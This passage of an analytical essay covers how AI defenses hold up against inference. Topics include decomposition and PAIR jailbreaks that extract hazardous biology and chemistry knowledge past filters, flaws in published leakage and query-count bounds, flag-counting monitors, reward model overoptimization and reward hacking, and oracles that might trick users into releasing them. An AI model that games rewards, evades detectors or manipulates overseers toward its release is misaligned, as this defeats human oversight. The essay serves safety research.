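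The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAIR, which was given six queries although its designers advertised it as working within twenty. Glukhov and colleagues also suggest that PAIR did worse because a single prompt has to get a flagged question past the filters and get a clear answer to it. A more important limitation is that the scores measure a small model's improvement only against its own unaided performance, and a textbook or a search engine might have helped it just as much. WMDP's questions are also only a proxy, and experts did not consider them explicitly dangerous.

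The 2025 version used 744 questions, including some on computer security, and four target models, one of which was a version of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had modified to *unlearn* hazardous biology and computer security. Unlearning cut the model's own score on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%; guessing would give 25%. Decomposition still extracted about as much from the targets with extra defenses as from the ordinary model, plausibly because the unlearned model retained many of the separate facts even though it could no longer combine them. Decomposition failed on some questions, either because the small model left out context that the larger one needed or because the answer was a single fact with no useful parts.

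### A bound for questions fixed in advance

To protect a model against inference, Glukhov and colleagues propose *information censorship*. A defense meets this standard if the expected impermissible leakage over k exchanges stays below a set limit, whichever queries the adversary sends and whichever of a given collection of beliefs the adversary starts from. Checking every possible set of k queries is hopeless, so they look for a rule that starts from a limit ε on each single exchange. If A is the answer to the forbidden question and Y₁, Y₂, … are the replies, their theorem says that

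total leakage ≤ kε + Σⱼ I(Yⱼ ; Y₁, …, Yⱼ₋₁ | A),

where j runs from 2 to k. The sum is a dependence term. It measures how much the replies reveal about each other once the forbidden answer is known.

A secret recipe shows why the dependence term is necessary. Suppose the recipe contains one of eight possible ingredients, and a numbered shopping list gives all eight in random order. One reply refers to the recipe's ingredient as item 5 on the list, and another gives the list. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the ingredient, so ε is zero, but together they identify it, a leak of 3 bits. The dependence term is also 3 bits, because anyone who knows the ingredient can find its position from the list. The exclusive-or example shows the same effect, and ordinary factual answers can produce it whenever one reply refers to something that another explains.

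The theorem covers only queries that the adversary fixes in advance. It therefore doesn't cover the paper's own attack, in which the small model reads the first three replies before it writes the next three questions. As with the lockers, an adaptive adversary can use a reply that reveals nothing forbidden to find the question that reveals most, so the limit of ε would again have to hold given everything the adversary has already seen. That limit is much harder to meet, because an adversary who has narrowed the answer to two possibilities can learn a lot from a hint that would be useless to a beginner.

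The proof also has a gap, even for fixed queries. Suppose the adversary believes the forbidden answer has a 1% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the first reply is always yes and the second always no. Otherwise, the replies are both yes or both no, with equal probability. Either reply alone can raise the adversary's belief only to about 2%, and its expected leakage is 0.0099 bits. But a yes followed by a no proves that the forbidden answer is correct, so the expected leakage from both replies together is 0.066 bits.

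The theorem's limit is only 0.020 bits. Its dependence term is zero here because Glukhov and colleagues calculate it only for forbidden answers, and the replies don't vary when the forbidden answer is correct. The last step of their proof treats a sum over forbidden answers as a complete mutual information, but this partial sum can be negative and mutual information can't. The rule holds if both terms count every possible answer, including permitted ones. A designer can therefore still use it by limiting ordinary mutual information, though this also restricts some replies that would only have misled the adversary.

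### What the guarantee costs honest users

Glukhov and colleagues show how a defense could enforce a limit on each exchange, using *randomized response*, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The system gives its real reply with probability t and otherwise a blank one. If a real reply can leak at most L, then replies leak at most t · L on average, so the system should set

t = ε / L.

Suppose a company wants to limit total leakage to 1 bit over 100 queries, a real reply leaks up to 0.5 bits, and the dependence term is zero. Each exchange may then leak 0.01 bits, so t is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. The other 98% of replies are blank, for honest users and attackers alike. If blank replies are worthless, the system keeps 2% of its usefulness on every question the defense covers.

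An attacker who sends the same question 100 times gets two real replies on average and has an 87% chance of getting at least one. A quota of two real replies per person would give the same limit of 1 bit, without making honest users ask an average of 50 times to get one real reply. Either way, the company has to know which queries come from the same person.

The guarantee is also an average, so it has the weakness Smith's program exposed. Suppose the forbidden fact is a random ten-bit code and one real reply could reveal all of it. To stay within 0.01 bits per exchange, the system would answer one query in a thousand. Over 100 queries, the attacker would still have a 9.5% chance of learning the whole code.

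Randomized response is a crude method, and a cleverer one might do less damage. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any defense that meets their standard. Suppose an honest user has a question with answer U. The information that a reply gives the user about U is at most

ε + H(U | A) + (what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question).

H(U | A) is the uncertainty about U that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer. The limit applies to every forbidden question and every adversary the designer considers, so only the smallest total matters.

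Suppose a doctor wants to know which of eight antidotes works against a poison, and anyone who knew the forbidden fact could tell. Then H(U | A) is zero, and the doctor can learn almost nothing unless the reply also points toward permitted answers. If the forbidden fact would only narrow the choice to four antidotes, the limit on what the doctor can learn rises by 2 bits, and a useful hint becomes possible. Someone who wants a soup recipe is unaffected, because the forbidden facts have little to do with soup. So the theorem proves a conflict for people, such as doctors, whose work overlaps with what the company wants to withhold, but it doesn't show that a typical user would lose much.

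### A minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin look at adaptive attacks from the other direction and ask how many queries an attacker needs. They describe an attack as an attempt to infer a hidden property T, such as a developer's secret instructions or whether a jailbreak will succeed. Each query returns a signal Z, which includes everything the service shows the user. They call the mutual information between Z and T the *leaked bits per query*, and claim that every attack, adaptive or not, needs at least

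log₂(1 / error) / (leaked bits per query)

queries, where the error is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. This would be very useful to a company, because it would turn a decision about what to show users into a safe limit on the number of queries. The NeurIPS conference made the paper one of its Spotlights in 2025.

The formula is wrong for the simplest kind of secret. Let T be yes or no with equal probability, and let the system answer truthfully when asked for T. One reply leaks 1 bit, which reveals T. But for an error of 0.001, the formula gives about ten queries, whose replies would have to leak 10 bits about a secret that contains only 1.

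The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects errors to information. Someone who can usually guess T correctly has little uncertainty left about it, so the replies must have supplied nearly all of its entropy. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1 / error), but they conclude from this that the replies must have supplied at least log₂(1 / error) bits, which doesn't follow. When little uncertainty remains, the replies have supplied close to the entropy of T, and they can't supply more than that, however accurate the guess has to be.

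For a secret with K equally likely values, Fano's inequality actually gives a minimum of

((1 − error) · log₂ K − 1) / (leaked bits per query).

The paper also includes this version, as a step toward the simpler formula. The minimum depends mainly on the size of the secret and hardly at all on the error. For a 128-bit key and replies that leak 1 bit each, it is 127 queries at an error of 0.001. The simpler formula gives ten, which is correct as a lower bound but nearly useless. At that error, the simpler formula follows from Fano's inequality only if the secret has more than about 2,000 possible values. It can therefore overstate how many queries an attacker needs to learn a yes-or-no answer, and it greatly understates how many are needed to learn a long secret.

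Even Fano's version may not hold when the attacker adapts, because of the gap shown in the locker example. It does hold if the leakage per query is taken as the maximum over all beliefs the attacker could hold along the way, and if each reply uses fresh randomness.

The logarithm reappears when replies are noisy. Suppose each reply gives the secret bit correctly with some fixed probability and the errors are independent. Any number of agreeing replies could all be wrong, so each further reduction in the error probability takes more queries. The table shows how many queries an attacker needs for an error probability of at most 0.001.

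| Chance that a reply is correct | Claimed minimum | Needed, if the number is fixed in advance | Average, if the attacker stops once sure enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 51% | 34,500 | 23,900 | 8,600 |

When replies are very noisy and the number of queries is fixed in advance, the formula's estimate is roughly the right size, and it gets closer as the attacker demands more certainty. An attacker who can stop early needs only about a quarter as many queries. An appendix in Kaneko and Baldwin's preprint analyzes this kind of attacker. It assumes that a language model could produce any token whatever the secret is, which makes every reply somewhat noisy. But it equates the leaked bits with the average evidence each reply gives for the true value, a different quantity that determines how quickly such an attacker finishes. When replies are 90% reliable,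 each reply gives an average of 2.5 bits of evidence but leaks 0.53 bits.

A more basic problem is that limiting what replies reveal about T does not stop an attacker who repeats jailbreak attempts until one succeeds by chance. As Glukhov and colleagues' distinction makes clear, someone who attempts a jailbreak wants a harmful reply, not an accurate belief about whether the attempt will work. An attacker may know for certain that 500 attempts failed and still have no harmful reply, or may get one by luck on the first try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 688 attempts bring the chance of total failure below 0.001, even if the attacker learns nothing from any reply. Only limiting the number of attempts or lowering the success rate of each one would help.

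### What the measured query counts support

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They compared four levels of disclosure: the reply text alone, the text with the model's reasoning, the text with token probabilities, and all three. For each combination, they estimated the bits leaked per query and counted the queries an attack needed, up to 2,000. They then plotted the number of queries against the leakage on logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, the points should lie on a line with a slope of −1.

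The average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed prompt didn't show this pattern, with average slopes from −0.32 to 0.26. This makes sense because an attack that ignores token probabilities can't benefit from seeing them.

The slopes are weaker support for the theory than they look. In the jailbreak tests, a safety classifier decided from the reply alone whether an attack had succeeded. The full reply therefore determines success, and token probabilities can't add any information about it. The true leakage is the entropy of the outcome, which depends on the success rate. If that rate falls from one in 30 to one in 1,000, the average number of attempts rises by a factor of 33 and the entropy falls by a factor of about 18. This gives a slope of −1.2 on the plot, even without any link between what attackers learn and how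 fast they succeed.

The fit is also suspiciously good. For one OLMo model, the smallest p-value among the three attack types is 0.978. Even if the true slope were exactly −1, three independent tests would all give p-values of at least 0.978 only about once in 94,000 times. The error estimates are probably too wide, or the table's values are not what its caption describes.

The estimates are also hard to use for setting query limits. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate mutual information in three ways, each designed to give a lower bound, and took the highest of the three. They call this conservative, but an underestimate is dangerous for a company deciding how many queries to allow, because it makes an attack look slower than it is. The company would need an upper bound on leakage, which is much harder to get from samples.

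The query counts still give a company good reason to hide token probabilities and full reasoning, as Anthropic does with Claude's reasoning, but no good reason to set a query limit with the formula. Attacks needed far fewer queries when the attacker could see token probabilities or the model's full reasoning, and this held across several model families and three different goals. Attacks took longer when the replies were less random.

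MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, nevertheless recommends treating leaked bits times permitted queries as a budget. It warns that the estimates are approximate and omit leaks through response times and caching. It also notes that even if an attack needs many queries in theory, a service with a weak moderation classifier is not protected. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) later used the formula unchanged to compare attacks that extract personal data from AI agents' memory.

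### Judging a series of requests together

If harmless answers can add up, an obvious response is to judge them together. The simplest way is to keep the existing filters and count how often each user triggers them. Glukhov and colleagues' flag counts give a rough idea of how well this would work. Of their attacks, PAIR with Mistral on chemistry raised the most flags per query, about one for every three, and decomposition with Llama on biology raised the fewest, one for every 200.

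Honest users also trigger filters. Suppose they do so on 0.4% of requests, the rate at which Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked real tool calls. A monitor could then use the betting method that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied to stolen weights, and raise an alarm when its stake reaches 200. If its odds were set using each attacker's known flag rate, the monitor would need roughly the following numbers of requests to detect them.

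| Attack | Flags per 100 requests | Requests before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral, chemistry | 35 | 4 |
| Decomposition, Mistral, biology | 5.7 | 54 |
| Decomposition, Llama, biology | 0.5 | 45,000 |

The last figure is very rough because it comes from a handful of flags. But a monitor that counts flags can hardly distinguish an attacker who triggers the filters about as often as everyone else, and each forbidden question in the experiment took at most six queries.

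False alarms are a problem even when such a monitor catches the attacks. A stake of 200 limits the chance of ever flagging a given honest user to at most 0.5%. With a million honest users, that could mean 5,000 false alarms. If the monitor also caught all 100 attackers in a group that size, 98% of the people it flagged would be innocent. The company could not sensibly ban everyone flagged, so someone would have to read their conversations.

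To catch a careful decomposition attack, the monitor has to consider the content of the replies. It could do this directly by measuring impermissible leakage. Before the system sends a reply, the monitor would give a test model that reply and everything the user has already received, then check whether the test model has become much better at answering any forbidden question. If so, the system would withhold the reply. This resembles a privacy filter, which stops a session before the total privacy loss exceeds a budget. The check would account for adaptive queries and for facts that matter only in combination, because it uses the actual transcript instead of adding up separate limits.

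The method would take a lot of computation, up to 744 checks per reply with the 744 questions from the 2025 experiment. It would also protect only the questions on the company's list, and only against adversaries who are no better at drawing conclusions than the test model. When the monitor withholds a reply, the user can infer that the last question was close to something forbidden. The monitor might also stop many honest users. A microbiology student who works through a textbook will eventually have received enough to answer some of the forbidden questions, and nothing in the transcript would distinguish the student from an attacker.

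To judge requests together, the company must also be able to connect them. Decomposition attacks use a separate conversation for each question, so a monitor that checks one conversation at a time gets only one piece. A monitor that checks one account at a time has the same weakness if the attacker has thousands of accounts. Glukhov and colleagues also mention work by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt in which an attacker combines a capable, well-protected model with a weaker one without safeguards. The capable model does the hard but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker one turns them into something harmful, which the company running the capable model can't see.

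A monitor that judges what replies add up to intrudes on users' privacy much more than one that counts flags. To count flags, a company has to store only one number per account, and it can delete the conversations. Judging the replies together requires keeping every user's conversations, or detailed summaries of them, for as long as an attack might last. To catch someone who spreads six questions over three months, the company needs three months of everyone's conversations, linked across accounts. Those records would include medical and legal questions from people who did nothing wrong, and an intruder or a court could obtain them.

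Differential privacy can't remove this exposure. It would require the monitor's verdict on a user to be almost equally likely whatever that user had asked, so the monitor could not single anyone out. A company can reduce the exposure by keeping summaries only on forbidden topics and deleting them after a fixed period. But if an attacker waits longer than that between questions, the monitor will have no summary of the earlier ones.

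## A reward model consulted throughout training

An overseer's answers can together reveal information about it even when nobody intends an attack. When developers train a chatbot, they often consult a *reward model* thousands or millions of times. To build the reward model, they ask people which of two responses is better, then train it to predict these choices by giving each response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The adjusted chatbot then writes the next batch.

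Each response the reward model scores is an adaptive query, because earlier scores have shaped the model that wrote it. If the reward model gives undeserved high scores to some kind of response, such as very long ones, training will tend to produce more of them. When the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, this is called *overoptimization*. Unlike overfitting to a test set, it can also result from lasting errors in the reward model's judgment, which using more prompts doesn't remove.

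### Gold and proxy scores

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

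They optimized using *best-of-n* selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning does change the model. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To put both methods on one scale, the team measured how far the optimized model had moved from the starting model. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

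D = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) is the probability after optimization. The sum runs over all responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that used to answer yes half the time and now does so 90% of the time has moved 0.37 nats.

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this is only an upper limit. If a model has just two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model rarely repeats a response.

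If d is the square root of D, the gold scores fit these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 responses per prompt, and the gold score returns to its starting value at 16 nats. Halving β would move the peak to 16 nats and double its height. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

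Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though the improvement followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not help. The size of the language model being optimized mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

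Random errors alone don't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that differ from anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in that data and no better beyond it.

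### More data, and larger reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the amount of data. In their theory, the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of D, the average gain in quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2aM)}),

where a is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons can identify good responses only among those that someone has compared, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

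The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which is right. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies. The experiment used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, and did not involve training a chatbot.

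The theory sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why quality falls. A reward model that made the best possible use of its comparisons would not, on average, overrate the responses that training selects, so extra optimization would be wasted but harmless. Quality falls when reward models make poorer use of their comparisons.

Many current reward models have exploitable weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) paired good responses with ones that exploit known weaknesses of reward models. Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. One with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of weakness. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, which compared reward models of the same design trained on the same data, but it makes size a poor guide when choosing among different reward models. The survey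 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports overoptimization in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

### Two limits on a rare output

Suppose the starting model writes a certain type of response, such as code with a hidden backdoor, with probability p. A developer may want to know how common such responses could become if the reward model wrongly gives them top scores.

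Best-of-n can return a response containing the backdoor only if at least one of the n samples contains it. If each sample has probability p of containing the backdoor, the probability of returning such a response is at most n·p. With p at one in a million and n = 1,000, this limit is 0.001. It holds even if an attacker designed the reward model, because all n samples come from a model that the scores haven't changed. The same calculation bounds the errors of a test set when a developer fixes all the queries in advance.

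In reinforcement learning the model does change, so developers often limit its divergence from the starting model instead. Let q be the probability of a backdoor after training. Grouping all responses into those with a backdoor and those without can't increase the divergence, so

D ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right side is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, which gives

q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

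With the same p and D = 5.9 nats, the value for best-of-1,000, the limit is 0.48. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a model that writes a backdoor 47.8% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly as before is about 5.9 nats from the starting model.

The divergence limit is so much weaker because it limits only an average of logarithms. Beirami and colleagues derived exact probabilities for best-of-n, which imply that it can't make any response more than n times as likely. A limit on the average, however, lets training concentrate the whole change on one rare type of response. Going from one in a million to 47.8% multiplies its probability by 478,000, but the logarithm of that is only 13. If the backdoor starts out a thousand times rarer, the best-of-n limit also falls a thousandfold, while the divergence limit falls only from 0.48 to 0.32. Smith's key-printing program shows the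 same weakness in mutual information, which is also an average of logarithms.

Developers usually average over prompts as well, so a model could stay within 5.9 nats by writing a backdoor every time on 43% of prompts and leaving its behavior on the other 57% unchanged.

A stricter measure, the *chi-squared divergence*, averages the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) itself over the new model's responses and subtracts one. The table sets each limit at the level best-of-1,000 reaches and shows how common a one-in-a-million type of response could become.

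| What the developer limits | Level for best-of-1,000 | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio for any response | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 499 | 0.022 |
| KL divergence | 5.9 nats | 0.48 |

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared the two divergences in five environments and found that limiting chi-squared often prevented reward hacking better than limiting KL.

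A developer could also use KL with a much lower limit. To keep q at 0.001, D would have to be about 0.006 nats, a thousandth of 5.9. (This figure comes from the longer inequality, because the simple formula never gives less than 5% for this p.) If the gain in quality grows with √D, this limit would give up about 97% of the gain at 5.9 nats.

Training won't necessarily turn a one-in-a-million response into a common one. The model has to write the response before the reward model can score it. If the model stayed fixed, as it does when drawing a batch of samples, a run of 320,000 responses would have only a 27% chance of containing one. But training changes the model, and might first reinforce a milder and more common version of the response, which would make the extreme version more likely.

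A divergence limit can also fail because p isn't small. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the limit controls reward hacking only relative to the starting model's own rate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this becomes a serious problem for advanced agents. The starting model usually predicts human text, and in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor can't rule out that a person would do something strange. Strange actions then have a substantial starting probability, so the agent can adopt them without diverging much. They say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though an experiment on a language model suggested that the theory may matter in practice.

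*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a different failure, in which the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose a share 1/x² of the starting model's responses wrongly get a score of x or more. A model could then raise its average score by at least 1,000 by giving responses that score a million or more once in a thousand times. This would move it only 0.02 nats from the starting model, and its responses would be no better. This can't happen if the developer caps the scores.

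### How much one score can teach

A developer could try to limit how much information training gets from the reward model instead of how far training moves the chatbot. If the chatbot writes k responses to a prompt and each either passes or fails, the scores carry at most k·H(R) bits, where H(R) is the entropy of a single score (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*). H(R) is 1 bit when half the responses pass and 0.08 bits when 1% do. A numerical score can carry more, up to 16 bits if it is stored in 16 bits.

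Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information a model receives over a whole training run, counting one bit per *episode* (a complete response with its score). Its own run used about 10,000 math problems with 32 responses each, which gives about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, provides far more information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of model capacity per token of training data, while an episode of reinforcement learning can take thousands of tokens to provide a single bit.

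These totals are tiny compared with the size of a language model, but they are far too large for a safety guarantee. Under the bound on adaptive queries, k leaked bits can raise the probability of failure by a factor of up to 2^k, so twenty bits are enough to void a guarantee that starts at one in a million.

Very few bits can also change a model's behavior a great deal. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust a 7-billion-parameter model by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 76% to 91%. Part of this gain may reflect the test format, since another table in the paper lists the model at 88.2% on the same problems before this training. In that table, training the 13 numbers still raised average accuracy across six sets of math problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

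*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Most of the bits in pretraining concern details of text that don't matter for the task, whereas every score concerns success at the task. The scores are enough only if the starting model is already close to what the developer wants. If the reward model is flawed, its scores train the model just as efficiently toward whatever it overrates.

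A small update gives some protection against overfitting. There are at most 2²⁰⁸ possible 208-bit updates, so for 7,500 randomly chosen problems, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that every such update has a training accuracy within about 10 percentage points of its true accuracy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves bounds of this kind by compressing updates in the same way. But the guarantee applies to the score, which may not match what the developer wants. If the reward model overrates confident nonsense on new prompts as well, the bound implies only that the nonsense will keep scoring well.

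The limit of one bit per episode is also a weaker guide than it seems to how much a model memorizes. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small model on addition problems in two ways, until it reached about the same accuracy with each. The model stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples when it was shown the correct answers, and about 57 with reinforcement learning. It could memorize examples under reinforcement learning because it usually produced the correct answer without help, and the whole text of a rewarded response contributes to the update, not just one bit.

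Tan and colleagues also planted two-digit secret codes that the model could learn only from training. The model stored 92% of the information in the codes when it was shown the answers, but none when it was trained with reinforcement learning. Even for a code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were right. This is good evidence that ordinary training is a poor way to extract secrets from an answer checker. We can infer little from it about a deliberate attacker, who would try each possible code once and need at most 100 guesses.

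### Retraining, ensembles and stopping early

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the chatbot's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curves that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add β·d·ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to three would then help as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable method, although it left less room for optimization.

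Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, which together are called an **ensemble**. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against a reward model gives nearly the true gain if its scores are close enough to the true ones, and that averaging can bring them closer. Averaging helps more when the members make different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four members reduces the variance of the error by 37.5%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than half.

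According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles resist reward hacking better if their members come from separate pretraining runs than if they differ only in the last stage of training, but all members still share some failures. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on math problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising.

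**Stopping early** takes no extra work if the developer knows when the gold score peaks. In the 2022 experiment, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as ending training sooner, though the result may depend on the settings. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would allow only about 2.3 more nats. The rule doesn't give the starting level, so someone still has to find the peak with a better judge than the reward model.

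A small number of human ratings can be enough for that. If a developer saves 20 versions of a chatbot during training and asks people to rate them only after training ends, the ratings can't influence the training, so the 20 versions are like test-set queries fixed in advance.

### Overseers kept out of training

The same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that developers should use such a detector to reject finished models, not to train them. Someone looking for a French speaker can ask passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first one who succeeds probably speaks French. If someone has already put up posters offering a million pounds for the translation, the first passer-by will look it up.

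Suppose 10% of training runs produce a model with the intended goals, and the detector passes 90% of these models and 5% of the others. A model that passes then has the intended goals with probability two thirds. This stays true even if the first six models fail, as long as each new run is independent of the earlier verdicts. But if training against the detector raised the pass rate of the other models to 90% as well, the probability that a passing model has the intended goals would be only 10%, the same as before the test.

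Rejecting models is expensive because getting one that passes would take more than seven complete training runs on average. It also depends on having a good detector and a decent share of good models to begin with. If only 1% of models have the intended goals and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of having those goals.

Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Still, training needs some overseers to provide a signal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* observes that training on imperfect measures of good behavior can help produce good behavior. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it.

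An overseer held in reserve can lose its independence if a developer changes the training data after every failed check and tries again, because its verdicts then shape the model through the developer's choices. This feedback works like a reward model's but more slowly, with perhaps a dozen queries instead of millions. To limit it, the developer can keep another detector that nobody consults until the final decision, as Kaggle does with the hidden part of its test set.

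## AI oracles whose answers change the world they describe

With an AI oracle, the untrusted party may be the one answering the questions, whereas in most of the cases so far it asks them. People might want help from an AI that forecasts or designs much better than they do, without letting it act in the world. But *Predicting perverse donors* points out that even a system that only makes predictions can push events in strange directions, because people act on what they read.

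Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and picks whichever answer earns it the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick its users into releasing it, and that a released oracle gets the maximum reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always gives such an answer. One of their two designs excludes the dangerous answer from the oracle's options, and the other removes the incentive to give it.

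### A short list of answers

In the *low-bandwidth oracle*, the users write a list of answers they are confident are safe, and the oracle has to pick one. The list can be as short as yes and no. For more general questions, the users could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Like the small message criterion for covert channels, this limits the size of a single message, not a long-run rate.

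Suppose the list contains N companies and the users want to know whose shares will do best next week. They wait a week, rank the companies, and pay the oracle

(N − rank) / (N − 1),

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The payment ends the *episode*, and the oracle must have no interest in anything that happens later. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe one at a time and lead to its release when combined.

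Users read an oracle's answer before they know the outcome, so their reaction can make the answer true. If the oracle predicts that a company's share price will rise, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

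Armstrong later used a simulation to test limiting an oracle to a short list of answers. The oracle had to predict a number between −5 and 5 that partly depended on its own prediction. A tiny range around 2.5 represented cheating, such as tricking a person or hacking the measurement, and earned a perfect score. An oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers never found the cheat, but one that could choose from 101 values, in steps of 0.1, found it and from then on gave no other answer. The short list also excluded the best honest answer, −2.5, which had an expected squared error of 0.25. The lowest expected squared error the 11-value oracle could achieve was 1.

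Increasing the number of possible answers from 11 to 101 only raises the capacity from 3.5 bits to 6.7. The 11-value oracle avoided the cheat because the cheat wasn't among its possible answers. If Armstrong had put the cheat at 2, that oracle would have found it too.

### Two five-bit oracles

Suppose the users trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together the oracles can send 32 × 32 = 1,024 combined messages, and the users have no reason to trust all of them. If one of them would lead to the oracles' release, each oracle can supply half of it.

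Whether two oracles have a reason to combine their answers into a message that gets them released depends on when the users reward them. Suppose each oracle is asked for the correct position of one dial on a lock with two dials of 32 positions each. If the first dial clicks at its correct position, the users can check the first oracle's answer immediately, reward it and shut it down before running the second. The first oracle gains nothing from later events, so it gives the correct position. But if the lock opens only when both dials are right, the users can't check the first answer until they have read both. Both rewards then depend on what happens after the users have seen the full ten-bit message. If that message gets the oracles released, both receive more reward than they could have by answering honestly.

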